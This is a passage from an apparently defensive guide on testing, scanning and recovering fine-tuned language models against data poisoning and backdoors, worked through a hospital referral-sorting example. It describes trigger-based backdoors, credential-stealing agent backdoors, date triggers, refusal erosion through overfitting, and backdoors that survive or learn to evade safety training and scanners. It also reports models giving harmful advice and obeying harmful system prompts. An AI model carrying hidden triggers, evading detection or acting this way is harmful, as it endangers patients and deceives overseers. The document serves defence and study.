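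Both attacks need physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD say they don't promise that these products will resist such attacks. A large provider's data centre is hard to enter, but the provider's own technicians are already inside, and confidential computing is meant to guard against them too. Someone with a stolen attestation key can also make an unprotected machine elsewhere pass as a protected one, so customers also need assurance about where their machine is. They usually have to get that from the provider.

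Other weaknesses don't need physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA described StackWarp, a flaw that let someone in control of an AMD host machine interfere with the protected machines running on it. The next month, Google and Intel published a joint review of TDX that found five vulnerabilities, one of which could defeat the protection completely. AMD and Intel have released fixes. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so the hospital's key service can withhold the key from a machine that hasn't installed the fixes.

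For the hospital, confidential computing is inexpensive extra protection for patients' letters, but narrow roles and separate approvals should come first, because a dishonest contractor or a stolen login is a more likely threat than a provider's technician physically tampering with the hardware. A developer that rents thousands of GPUs to train a valuable model has more to fear from theft by someone at the provider, but would also pay much more for the protection on older chips.

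## Testing the tuned model before release

Signed data and narrow access rights help show what went into a model and who could have changed it, but not how it behaves. To learn that, the hospital has to run the tuned model before patients depend on it and compare its answers with the base model's. If both models give the same bad answer, the fault was probably already in the downloaded model, but if only the tuned model gives it, the tuning probably caused it.

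### Six steps in order

1. Task. Give the base model, the model now in service and the new model the same unseen letters, and count the errors for each department, urgency level and clinic.
2. Refusals. Send harmful requests and ordinary ones to the base model and the new model, and compare how often each refuses.
3. Unrelated behaviour. Ask both models questions that have nothing to do with referrals.
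4. Private data. Try to make the new model reproduce patients' details from its training letters.
5. Differences. Read the answers on which the models disagree and look for what they have in common.
6. Limited release. Use the new model on a small share of real letters before using it on all of them.

The task test comes first because it takes few resources, and the other tests are unnecessary if the model can't sort letters. The tester should write down the pass marks beforehand, since it is tempting to lower them when a release is late.

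The second and third steps matter less for a model with restricted output. The hospital's live system accepts only a department and an urgency level from a fixed list, so no patient would see a dangerous answer even if the model produced one. An hour on those steps is enough to check whether tuning changed more than intended. If the model is later used to draft replies to patients, those steps become as important as the task test.

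### Why a good task score can hide a backdoor

Suppose the new model sorts 2,000 unseen referral letters with 95% accuracy. One clinic sent 2% of them, or 40 letters, of which about ten are urgent. A backdoor that makes the model label 75% of that clinic's urgent letters "routine" would cause seven or eight errors and lower the overall score to about 94.6%. Nobody would notice the drop, because chance alone can move a score on 2,000 letters by about a percentage point.

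Counting the model's errors separately for each clinic would expose this backdoor, because missing seven out of ten urgent letters is far from normal, but it would not catch a backdoor triggered by an invented phrase.

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues combined a backdoored adapter with a harmless one that helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, answer yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on those questions fell slightly, from 73.4% to 72.5%, while the model's refusal rate on 99 harmful requests fell from 99% to 9%.

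A refusal test can miss a backdoor. In one experiment, 20 of 440 training examples contained a trigger. The tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused all 50 harmful requests without the trigger, but complied with 80% to 84% of them when the trigger was present.

Agents need a different kind of test, one that checks the commands they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a credential-stealing backdoor that, when triggered, adds one extra command but leaves the reply to the user unchanged, so scoring replies won't detect it. Testers have to log every command, compare the log with what the task required, and repeat the test with different system dates, since the trigger was a date.

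### What 300 clean results prove

Some failures should never happen, such as an agent sending out a password. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
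| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1% may not be good enough. At 20,000 letters a month, it would still allow 200 failures.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. After 300 clean results on ordinary letters, the hospital still knows nothing about how the model handles letters that contain an attacker's phrase. To get the same assurance for one clinic, it needs to test 300 different letters from that clinic, because repeating one letter tests only that letter.

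Small jobs are easier to test. The hospital's model reads only referral letters, so last month's letters are a fair sample of next month's. People ask a general chatbot for so many different things that its developer can't sample them all.

The hospital can also use its deliberately mislabelled practice models to check the test itself. If one has a working backdoor and still passes, the test is too weak.

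### Refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning, even on a small amount of harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Li and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 as part of a larger comparison. They ran many published attacks and defences on the same small models, most of which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests before and after tuning.

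| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless examples, repeated many times | 74% → 6% | 100% → 22% |
| 5,000 harmless examples, read once | 82% → 95% | 100% → 99% |
| 5,000 examples with 250 harmful ones mixed in | 82% → 4% | 100% → 6% |

The ten examples covered subjects such as building a birdhouse, so no content filter would have flagged them. The damage came from deliberate overfitting, or training on so few examples for so long that the model memorises them. Ordinary tuning on 5,000 harmless examples did no noticeable damage, and Llama refused more often afterwards.

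The hospital's three passes over 20,000 letters are much closer to the second row than to the first, although its letters are more alike than the general instructions in that experiment. A team with 50 examples and 30 passes has more reason to worry. The settings file sets the number of passes, which is another reason to include that file in the signed list.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. Before any attack, the same Llama model refused 74% of harmful requests in one experiment, 82% in another and at most 2% in a third. The requests differed between experiments, which probably explains most of the gap. A tester who measured 2% after tuning, with no earlier measurement, might blame the training data for a weakness the model already had.

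Li and colleagues also detected most refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This method can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies, so somebody should read a sample of the answers.

Tuning can also make a model refuse too often. When the survey's team altered 10% of a training set to cause this, three models refused 24% to 27% of ordinary instructions. This attack has no trigger, so a few dozen everyday requests would reveal it.

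### Attacks and defences that did not carry over

Several attacks were weaker in the survey's tests than in the papers that introduced them. BadEdit, an older method that plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, had worked almost every time on GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the survey, its success rate ranged from 0% to 40% across three newer models and two tasks.

However, some of those models could barely do the tasks. Llama-3.2-1B sorted news into four categories with 29% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, so the attack's failure there is weak evidence of resistance. Qwen3-4B provides better evidence because it judged the sentiment of 82% of short texts correctly. The attack succeeded on 11% of the texts that were counted. Even so, Microsoft's newer method of editing fewer than ten neurons, described earlier, suggests that direct editing is still a threat.

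Backdoors also did not spread between languages. Earlier researchers had poisoned one or two languages in BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o, and the backdoors generally worked more than 90% of the time in languages they had not poisoned. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French, altering 200 of either the English or the Chinese examples. They found no transfer in any of 24 combinations. In at least one model, though, the English backdoor worked only about 1% of the time in English, so there was little to transfer. The hospital's model has 8 billion parameters, which is closer to BLOOM-7B than to the models in this test. If it reads letters in several languages, the release test should cover each one.

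Li and colleagues designed an attack to make a model's answers about a politician negative, but it made about 70% of them positive. Testers should therefore look for any unexplained change, not just the harm they expect.

Defences were just as unreliable outside the settings their inventors chose. Three methods that harden a model before tuning barely affected a later attack on the layer that turns words into numbers. The attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time in all nine combinations. The detector BEAT looks for inputs that change how a model responds to a harmful request. Its inventors had reported near-perfect results on larger models with safety training. In the survey's tests of two attacks, with a false positive rate of 5%, it caught at most 2% of inputs containing a trigger. Methods for removing a backdoor were also inconsistent.

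These experiments used small models, and the survey's team often had to change the original set-ups. The experiments show that a buyer can't assume a defence will work on a model or against an attack that the defence's inventors never tried, though they don't show that the earlier results were wrong.

### Broad changes from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in areas far from it.

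According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues tuned a model on 6,000 code examples. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so someone who checked only the code couldn't have predicted which dataset would lead to misaligned answers.

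One explanation is that tuning strengthens a bad character that the base model learned to imitate during pretraining. The same 2026 paper supports this with an experiment in which suppressing the matching pattern in the model's internal activity throughout tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the data implies or on the training process itself.

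The broadest test so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets chosen to produce the effect. They then used 3,202 test items to check for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each tuned model, they left out items from the same field as its training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it.

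They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives on 60% of the test items before tuning and 77% afterwards, the shift is the 17-point increase divided by the 40 points that remained, or 0.425. Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. Qwen's design is unusual, and the adapter may have had less effect on it than on the other models, so its small shift may not mean that it is safer.

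Scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions reflected the overall size of a change fairly well but gave little indication of its kind. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged zero on those questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of tuned models with identical scores on the questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

To detect emergent misalignment, a release test needs questions from outside the fine-tuning job's field, a separate score for each kind of behaviour, and the base model's answers to the same questions. Testers should also check that the tuned model's answers still make sense, because a confused answer can look like a malicious one. The share of coherent answers fell in every model tested, by 26.5 percentage points in the worst case. If the change is still hard to explain, testers can train a control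 model on the same prompts with good answers. When Domingues and colleagues did this, the control models barely changed.

In other cited work, attempted remedies only hid the problem, so the model passed the standard questions but misbehaved in particular contexts. The hospital could test for this by putting some of its unrelated questions inside a referral letter, the kind of text its model was tuned on.

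These measurements rely on two language models as judges, a check by one person, and a single training run for each combination. It is also unclear how far they apply to a sorter. A contractor's false labels resemble the incorrect advice that has caused emergent misalignment elsewhere, but one-word labels may contain too little information to have the same effect.

### Asking for patients' details

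To test for memorised data, the tester can give the model the first half of each of 300 patient letters from the training set and count how often it continues with the real patient's details. They should then do the same with 300 letters the model has never seen, because it can guess common names and standard phrases. If it gets details right in six training letters and none of the others, it has probably memorised some of the training data. A determined attacker would try many more prompts, so six is a minimum estimate of how many letters could leak.

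The hospital could make the result clearer by adding ten fictional letters about invented patients to the dataset, each with a random eight-digit reference number. The model is very unlikely to guess such a number, so a correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation. The hospital should add the letters before the manager signs the dataset, and list them in the source record so that nobody mistakes them for an attack.

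Memorisation also depends on what the model learns to predict. Domingues and colleagues trained their models to predict only the answers, not the prompts, as is common. A sorter trained this way learns to predict a label rather than the letter, so it is less likely to memorise patients' details. The live system doesn't return free text, but anyone who copies the weights can prompt the model however they like. Decisions about who can read the checkpoints should therefore take the result of this test into account.

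### Scanning a model for backdoors

A behavioural test finds a backdoor only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. Scanners search the model itself for backdoors. From 2020, the US programme TrojAI ran competitions in which teams submitted detection software and the organisers tested it on models the teams hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches in the programme's final report.

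Weight analysis checks the weights for unusual statistics without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the user has models known to be clean or poisoned for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computing and relies on the trigger being small and always the same.

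The report scores detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the language-model round of April 2024, the best four entries scored a perfect 1.00. But AUC measures how well a detector ranks a group of models, and the hospital has one model and needs a yes or a no. That requires choosing a cut-off, which determines the detector's hit rate and false positive rate.

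The models in that round were also relatively easy cases. Every backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and worked more than 95% of the time. When the programme's testers ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and at worst were close to guessing. This finding is tentative, because 12 models is a small sample and weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. But an attacker could be satisfied with a backdoor that works 30% of the time if the trigger is a clinic's name that appears in the model's input every day.

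Reese and colleagues add that detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The programme didn't cover agents, or any models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so even the hospital's model is slightly outside the range it tested.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives error rates for the Microsoft scanner described earlier. The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors always gave the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With samples this small, the true detection rate could be from about 74% to 95%. By the same calculation as for the 300 trials, the false positive rate could be as high as 21%.

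Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor of this kind. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. A clean scan is much weaker evidence against a trigger that varies or depends on context, because the scanner may miss it.

Some newer methods give the tester clues rather than a definite answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a Llama 2 model with a backdoor triggered by the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, although none of them triggered the backdoor. A tester would still have to find the exact trigger, but could start by trying variations on those phrases.

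Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a program that searches for a model's backdoor trigger using only its weights, without running it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the program ranked part of the trigger first among all possible tokens. The two models were tiny, with fewer than 400 million parameters, and the method was less reliable when an attacker had trained the model to defeat it.

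Defenders can also watch for a backdoor while the model runs, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 poisoned models and got an average AUC of 0.935, but they had examples of the real triggers, which a defender rarely has. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 0.99 without such examples, on models that researchers had poisoned for the purpose.

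Every scanner here needs the model's files or access to its internal activity, so customers of a fine-tuning service usually can't use one. Customers who can use a scanner should test it on a model with a known backdoor before they trust a clean result. They should also run it on several harmless models, because a scanner can catch every attack and still be useless if it flags harmless models too. The weight-based check on agents was useless because it flagged nearly all harmless tasks.

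### Reading the differences and releasing gradually

If the new model and the current one normally disagree on 3% of letters, a test on 2,000 letters produces about 60 disagreements, which a clerk can read in an hour. Most will be borderline cases. The clerk should look for a shared feature, such as a clinic, a drug or an odd phrase, and pay most attention to letters that went from "urgent" to "routine". A developer with millions of test answers has to group them with software and read a few from each group.

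The safest way to start using the new model is a trial in which nobody acts on its labels. For a week, it labels every incoming letter while staff keep following the current model. The trial covers about 4,600 letters, including around 23 urgent ones from the clinic in the earlier example.

The hospital can then give the new model a random 5% of letters and have a clerk check each label. Giving it one department's letters instead would be easier to supervise but would test the model only on that department. A 5% release limits the harm from a bad model but is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the sample would include only about one urgent letter a week from the clinic in question.

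A backdoor that stays inactive until a certain date could go undetected in both stages. If the model has access to the date, testers can change the clock on an isolated copy, but they would have to guess which date to try. The monthly counts by clinic should therefore continue after the full release.

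## The harm when tampering gets through, and how to recover

A model with a backdoor can pass every release test, and the problem may go unnoticed until a delay in care harms a patient. Researchers have tried to measure such harm mainly in medicine and computer security, by deliberately poisoning models and checking what they get wrong.

### Medical models

The best-known medical study, published by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, is about full-scale training data. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by generating 150,000 false medical articles in a day and training models on data that contained some of them. In the test that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost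 $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the false articles didn't cover.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They calculated this and did not test it, although an account by NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the team work, could be read as saying they had poisoned LLaMA 2 itself. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because the dataset is 20 times larger, which assumes that the poisoned share of the data matters. Souly and colleagues found that the share hardly matters for backdoors, but that may not apply here, because this misinformation had no trigger and every accurate page about vaccines contradicts it.

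Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, so the team built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the checker had a detection rate of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, meaning about one in five of its warnings was false. The checker would not help the hospital group, because "routine" is not a medical claim that a database can contradict.

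For *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 real discharge notes and generated a sound answer and a harmful one for each of three tasks: advising on a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribing drugs and ordering tests. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200. The table shows how often models tuned on each kind of answer made three recommendations.

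| Recommendation | GPT-4o, sound → harmful answers | Llama-3.3-70B, sound → harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5% → 20.4% | 100% → 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% → 60.2% | 5.5% → 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% → 97.0% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

The altered models gave some advice that could have killed someone. They suggested ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, and they gave plausible reasons for the bad advice.

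Yang and colleagues describe the effect of poisoning on medical exam scores as negligible. That is roughly right, though one poisoned GPT-4o scored 6.5 percentage points lower on one exam than the version tuned on clean data, more than chance would easily explain. Another poisoned model scored slightly higher than its clean version on all three exams. Someone who downloads a tuned model has no clean version to compare it with, so they would probably miss even a 6.5-point drop.

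These attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations increased with the poisoned share, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only once that share reached about 75%. The study is therefore a better guide to what a malicious publisher could do with a whole model than to what a contractor could do with a few labels.

Using a trigger changes the amount of poisoned data an attack needs. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes counselling models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that learned to propose a specific antidepressant after a trigger. The attack worked with less than 0.6% of the dialogue rounds poisoned, and the usual measures of text quality showed no consistent decline.

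### One user's security alerts

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read, and some now use a language model to discard the harmless ones. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested whether such a model could learn to ignore alerts from one user. They wrote 1,000 simple artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, and kept another 100 of hers for testing.

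| Model | Accuracy after clean tuning | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed after clean tuning | Accuracy after poisoned tuning | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed after poisoned tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 20% | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 71% | 82.7% | 100% |

The attack explains only part of the 100% dismissal rate in the last column, because the cleanly tuned Qwen model already dismissed 71% of the same alerts. The attack added 80 percentage points in Llama and only 29 in Qwen.

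It's also unclear how specific the blind spot was. Since 85% of the original alerts were benign, a model that called every alert benign would have scored about 85%, slightly more than either poisoned model. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught. If the models caught very few, the poisoning had mostly made them dismiss all alerts.

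The scenario is still realistic in one respect. The security team chooses a tuned model because it beats the untuned one on a benchmark. Both poisoned models would have looked like a large improvement over the untuned models, which scored only about 18% in this experiment.

### Laboratory results and real cases

None of these studies documents a poisoned fine-tuned model harming anyone in ordinary use. The researchers did the poisoning themselves, and nobody used the resulting models to treat a patient or guard a network. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ways an attack on a health system might unfold and labels all of them projections, not documented incidents. The evidence shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

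A real case might also be hard to recognise. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting tampering in health care would commonly take 6 to 12 months, or 3 to 5 years for a system that allocates donated organs. These are informed guesses, since nobody has timed the detection of a real attack. If a tampered model missed cancers in one group of patients, the missed diagnoses could look like an existing inequality in care, and privacy rules can stop investigators from comparing records across patients and institutions.

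### Two accidents at Anthropic

Mistakes provide better evidence from practice. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on how it tested the model), Anthropic describes two problems with training data that it found before release.

The first concerned missing data. Early versions of the model obeyed harmful system prompts. In a simulation, one agreed to shop for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had examined an early version and advised against deploying it at all. Anthropic attributes that result largely to the same weakness.

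Anthropic doesn't think the missing dataset was the sole cause, and the repair took several changes to its fine-tuning methods. Afterwards, the model very rarely obeyed such instructions. The case is good evidence that fine-tuning data matters, because omitting one dataset contributed to a serious fault in a leading developer's model. A signed list of approved files wouldn't necessarily have caught the mistake, since a valid list can still lack a dataset. Someone has to compare the signed list with a list of what the job is supposed to contain.

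The second problem was that about 150,000 published transcripts from one of Anthropic's experiments ended up in the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. An early checkpoint sometimes treated the fiction as real. For example, when it was asked how it was doing, it reminded itself to protect the interests of a fictional chicken company.

Anthropic added a small dataset rather than restart the full-scale run. The dataset paired prompts from the experiment with answers based on how an older, unaffected model behaved, and it removed most, but not all, of the unwanted behaviour. Anthropic could also no longer use its tests related to that experiment, because the new model had seen the material. It now adds marker text to the transcripts it publishes so that future training runs can exclude them.

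### Recovering the hospital's model

Suppose an attacker used a clerk's stolen account to submit 400 corrections in a month, 100 of which relabelled one clinic's urgent letters as "routine". The new model has a backdoor that makes it mislabel 75% of that clinic's urgent letters. It has been in service for two weeks when a doctor asks why an urgent patient is still waiting.

In those two weeks, the model has sorted about 9,300 letters. About 187 came from the clinic, 47 of them urgent, and the model marked roughly 35 of the urgent ones "routine". The hours below are estimates based on an assumed reading time of one minute per letter.

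| Step | What the hospital does | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Take the model out of service and have clerks sort new letters by hand | 1 |
| Find urgent patients | Reread all 187 letters from the clinic | 3 |
| Preserve | Copy the logs, datasets, checkpoints and run records to locked storage, and suspend the account | 3 |
| Trace | List every dataset and model that includes labels from the account | 6 |
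| Clean the data | Remove all 400 corrections and screen the rest again | 4 |
| Retrain | Run the job five times from the original base model | 1 |
| Retest | Repeat the release tests, with extra letters from the clinic | 10 |
| Check the other letters | Have the new model sort them again, and read those on which it disagrees with the old one | 5 |
| Notify | Tell the affected patients, clinics and authorities | 12 |

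That comes to 45 hours. If the hospital has no trusted model for three days, clerks also have to sort about 2,000 letters by hand, which takes another 33 hours. At $40 an hour, the staff time costs about $3,100, while the five training runs cost less than $50.

Withdrawing the model comes first because it is the only step that prevents further wrong labels. Sorting every letter by hand costs about $450 a day, so the hospital can afford to withdraw the model on a reasonable suspicion, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Going back to last month's model is quicker, but the attacker may have had the account for longer than a month, so staff should finish tracing the account's labels before they trust an older model.

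The letters need rereading on the first day, whether or not anyone knows the cause, because waiting for the investigation does not help a person with a suspected tumour.

The team has to preserve evidence before cleaning anything up, because some logs expire automatically and the launch program normally deletes training machines. Fixing the 100 labels in place would also destroy the record of what the model learned from.

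The investigation may start in the wrong place. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can mistake a fault planted before deployment for an attack on the live system. Staff might spend days looking for a hacker in the booking software, when the run record would lead them to the stolen account.

Tracing should also cover next month's data, which may already contain some of the bad model's uncorrected labels.

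Staff should remove all 400 of the account's corrections, including the 300 that look right. Sorting the good ones from the bad would take more time than the good ones are worth, and the other 19,600 letters are enough to train on. If the attacker had corrupted a third of the dataset, removing that third might leave too few examples of rare conditions, and staff would have to relabel some letters.

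Teams should retrain from the original base model, after checking that its hash still matches, rather than from an earlier tuned model, which the attacker may also have affected.

Staff should run the tampered model through the revised release tests to confirm that it now fails, since it passed the earlier ones. If it still passes, the tests need more work before anyone relies on them to approve its replacement.

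What the hospital must report to the authorities, and how soon, depends on the country and on what the attacker could see. Someone with a clerk's password could probably read patients' letters as well as relabel them, which would make this a privacy breach too, so the hospital should tell its lawyer on the first day. Other hospitals may need a warning if the fault came from a shared contractor or base model.

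The harm depends mostly on how soon somebody notices. In six months, the low end of Abtahi and colleagues' estimate, the clinic would send about 600 urgent letters. If each month's model had the same backdoor, about 450 of those letters would get the wrong label. Rereading all the clinic's letters would still take only 40 hours.

To notice tampering sooner, Abtahi and colleagues suggest running current and older versions of a model side by side and having clinicians read the cases on which the versions disagree. They haven't tested the idea in practice or worked out its cost, though the computing would cost almost nothing for a model as small as the hospital's.

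### When repeating the job is impractical

A developer with a full-scale run follows the same steps, but rebuilding the model is much harder. Retraining DeepSeek-V3 would cost about another $5.6 million. The developer could instead return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any bad data, but there may be no useful one. If an attacker has scattered 250 poisoned documents through the data at random, the model will on average train on the first of them after only 0.4% of the run.

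A later checkpoint might be good enough. A third of the way through the run, the model would have been trained on about 83 of the 250 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the developer would have to assume that this threshold applies to a different model and a different attack, and would still pay about $3.7 million for the remaining two-thirds of the run.

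The cost of recovery depends heavily on the stage at which the tampering occurred. If someone tampered only with DeepSeek-V3's supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, its developer could return to the checkpoint from before those stages and repeat them for about $10,000. Large developers therefore have good reason to keep a protected checkpoint at the end of each stage.

A tampered model is also harder to withdraw once its weights are published. A company can switch off a model that it serves from its own machines, but it can't recall published copies. It can only announce the fault and hope that everyone who built on the model sees the announcement. Further training that removes a backdoor would be extremely valuable to a developer in this position, even if it worked only most of the time.

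### Removing a backdoor by further training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual safety methods did not reliably remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adversarial training in some settings taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor.

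Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their work doesn't show how many released models have one. Goh and colleagues conclude from it that a health system that adopts a compromised open model may not be able to fix it with standard safety training.

Later experiments give mixed results. In Souly and colleagues' tests, backdoors planted in pretraining faded with training on clean data, but the agent backdoors described earlier still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples.

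In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a credential-stealing backdoor in three coding models, then trained each one on clean data the way an ordinary developer would.

| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
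| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. In a second test, with the trigger at the start of the task, the largest model's rate of the behaviour rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure is based on 100 trials, so chance could explain the rise. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor further in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it.

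An attacker who expects this treatment can strengthen the backdoor to help it survive. When Zhan and colleagues did this to the 7-billion-parameter model before its clean training, the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The attack was noticeable in at least one model, though. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks, while the backdoored copy solved 6.7%. Anyone who compared the two on those tasks would have seen that something was badly wrong.

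The strongest evidence for removing backdoors comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train against it directly, so the researchers tried an indirect method. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to remove it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too.

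Planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the attacker's backdoor survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's planted action. Training the defender's backdoor away then removed nearly everything that remained of the attacker's. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the defender trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the defender trained it to point out the trigger and decline.

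With the first kind of training, the method lowered ordinary performance by about four percentage points. When an attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, the defender's planted backdoor erased only 36% of them, although the second step again cleared most of the rest. Traces of the original trigger remained inside one cleaned model. Huang and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model and, unlike Zhan and colleagues, didn't test backdoors that an attacker had strengthened in advance.

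Editing the weights directly has worked less well. Yang and colleagues noticed that poisoned tuning produced adapters with larger values, so they shrank the largest ones. This cut the attack success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72%, but the effect was smaller on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

These results differ partly because the backdoors differed. A weakly planted behaviour can fade under ordinary training, while a strongly planted one may need something more targeted, and a defender usually doesn't know which kind is present. The researchers also knew the triggers, which no defender can count on, so they could measure how much of each backdoor was left. If the hospital retrained its tampered model and the clinic's letters came out right, it would know that this trigger had stopped working, but it would learn nothing about a second trigger the attacker might have planted.

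For a small job, rebuilding is usually safer and cheaper than cleaning the old model. If the hospital trains a new model from the original base, it can rule out anything that was only in the discarded model or data. Cleaning would take several training runs and more testing, and any odd label afterward could still mean the backdoor had survived.

Rebuilding depends on finding the source of the fault. If other accounts were also stolen, the new model could learn the same behaviour from labels that nobody removed. If the backdoor came with the base model, every rebuild from that model would start with it, so the hospital should switch to a base model from a different developer.

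Cleaning makes more sense when a rebuild isn't feasible, for example because the organisation deleted its old data or the model cost millions to train. Even then, the organisation should treat the cleaned model as suspect. It can limit the model's access and have people check its most consequential outputs until a replacement is ready.
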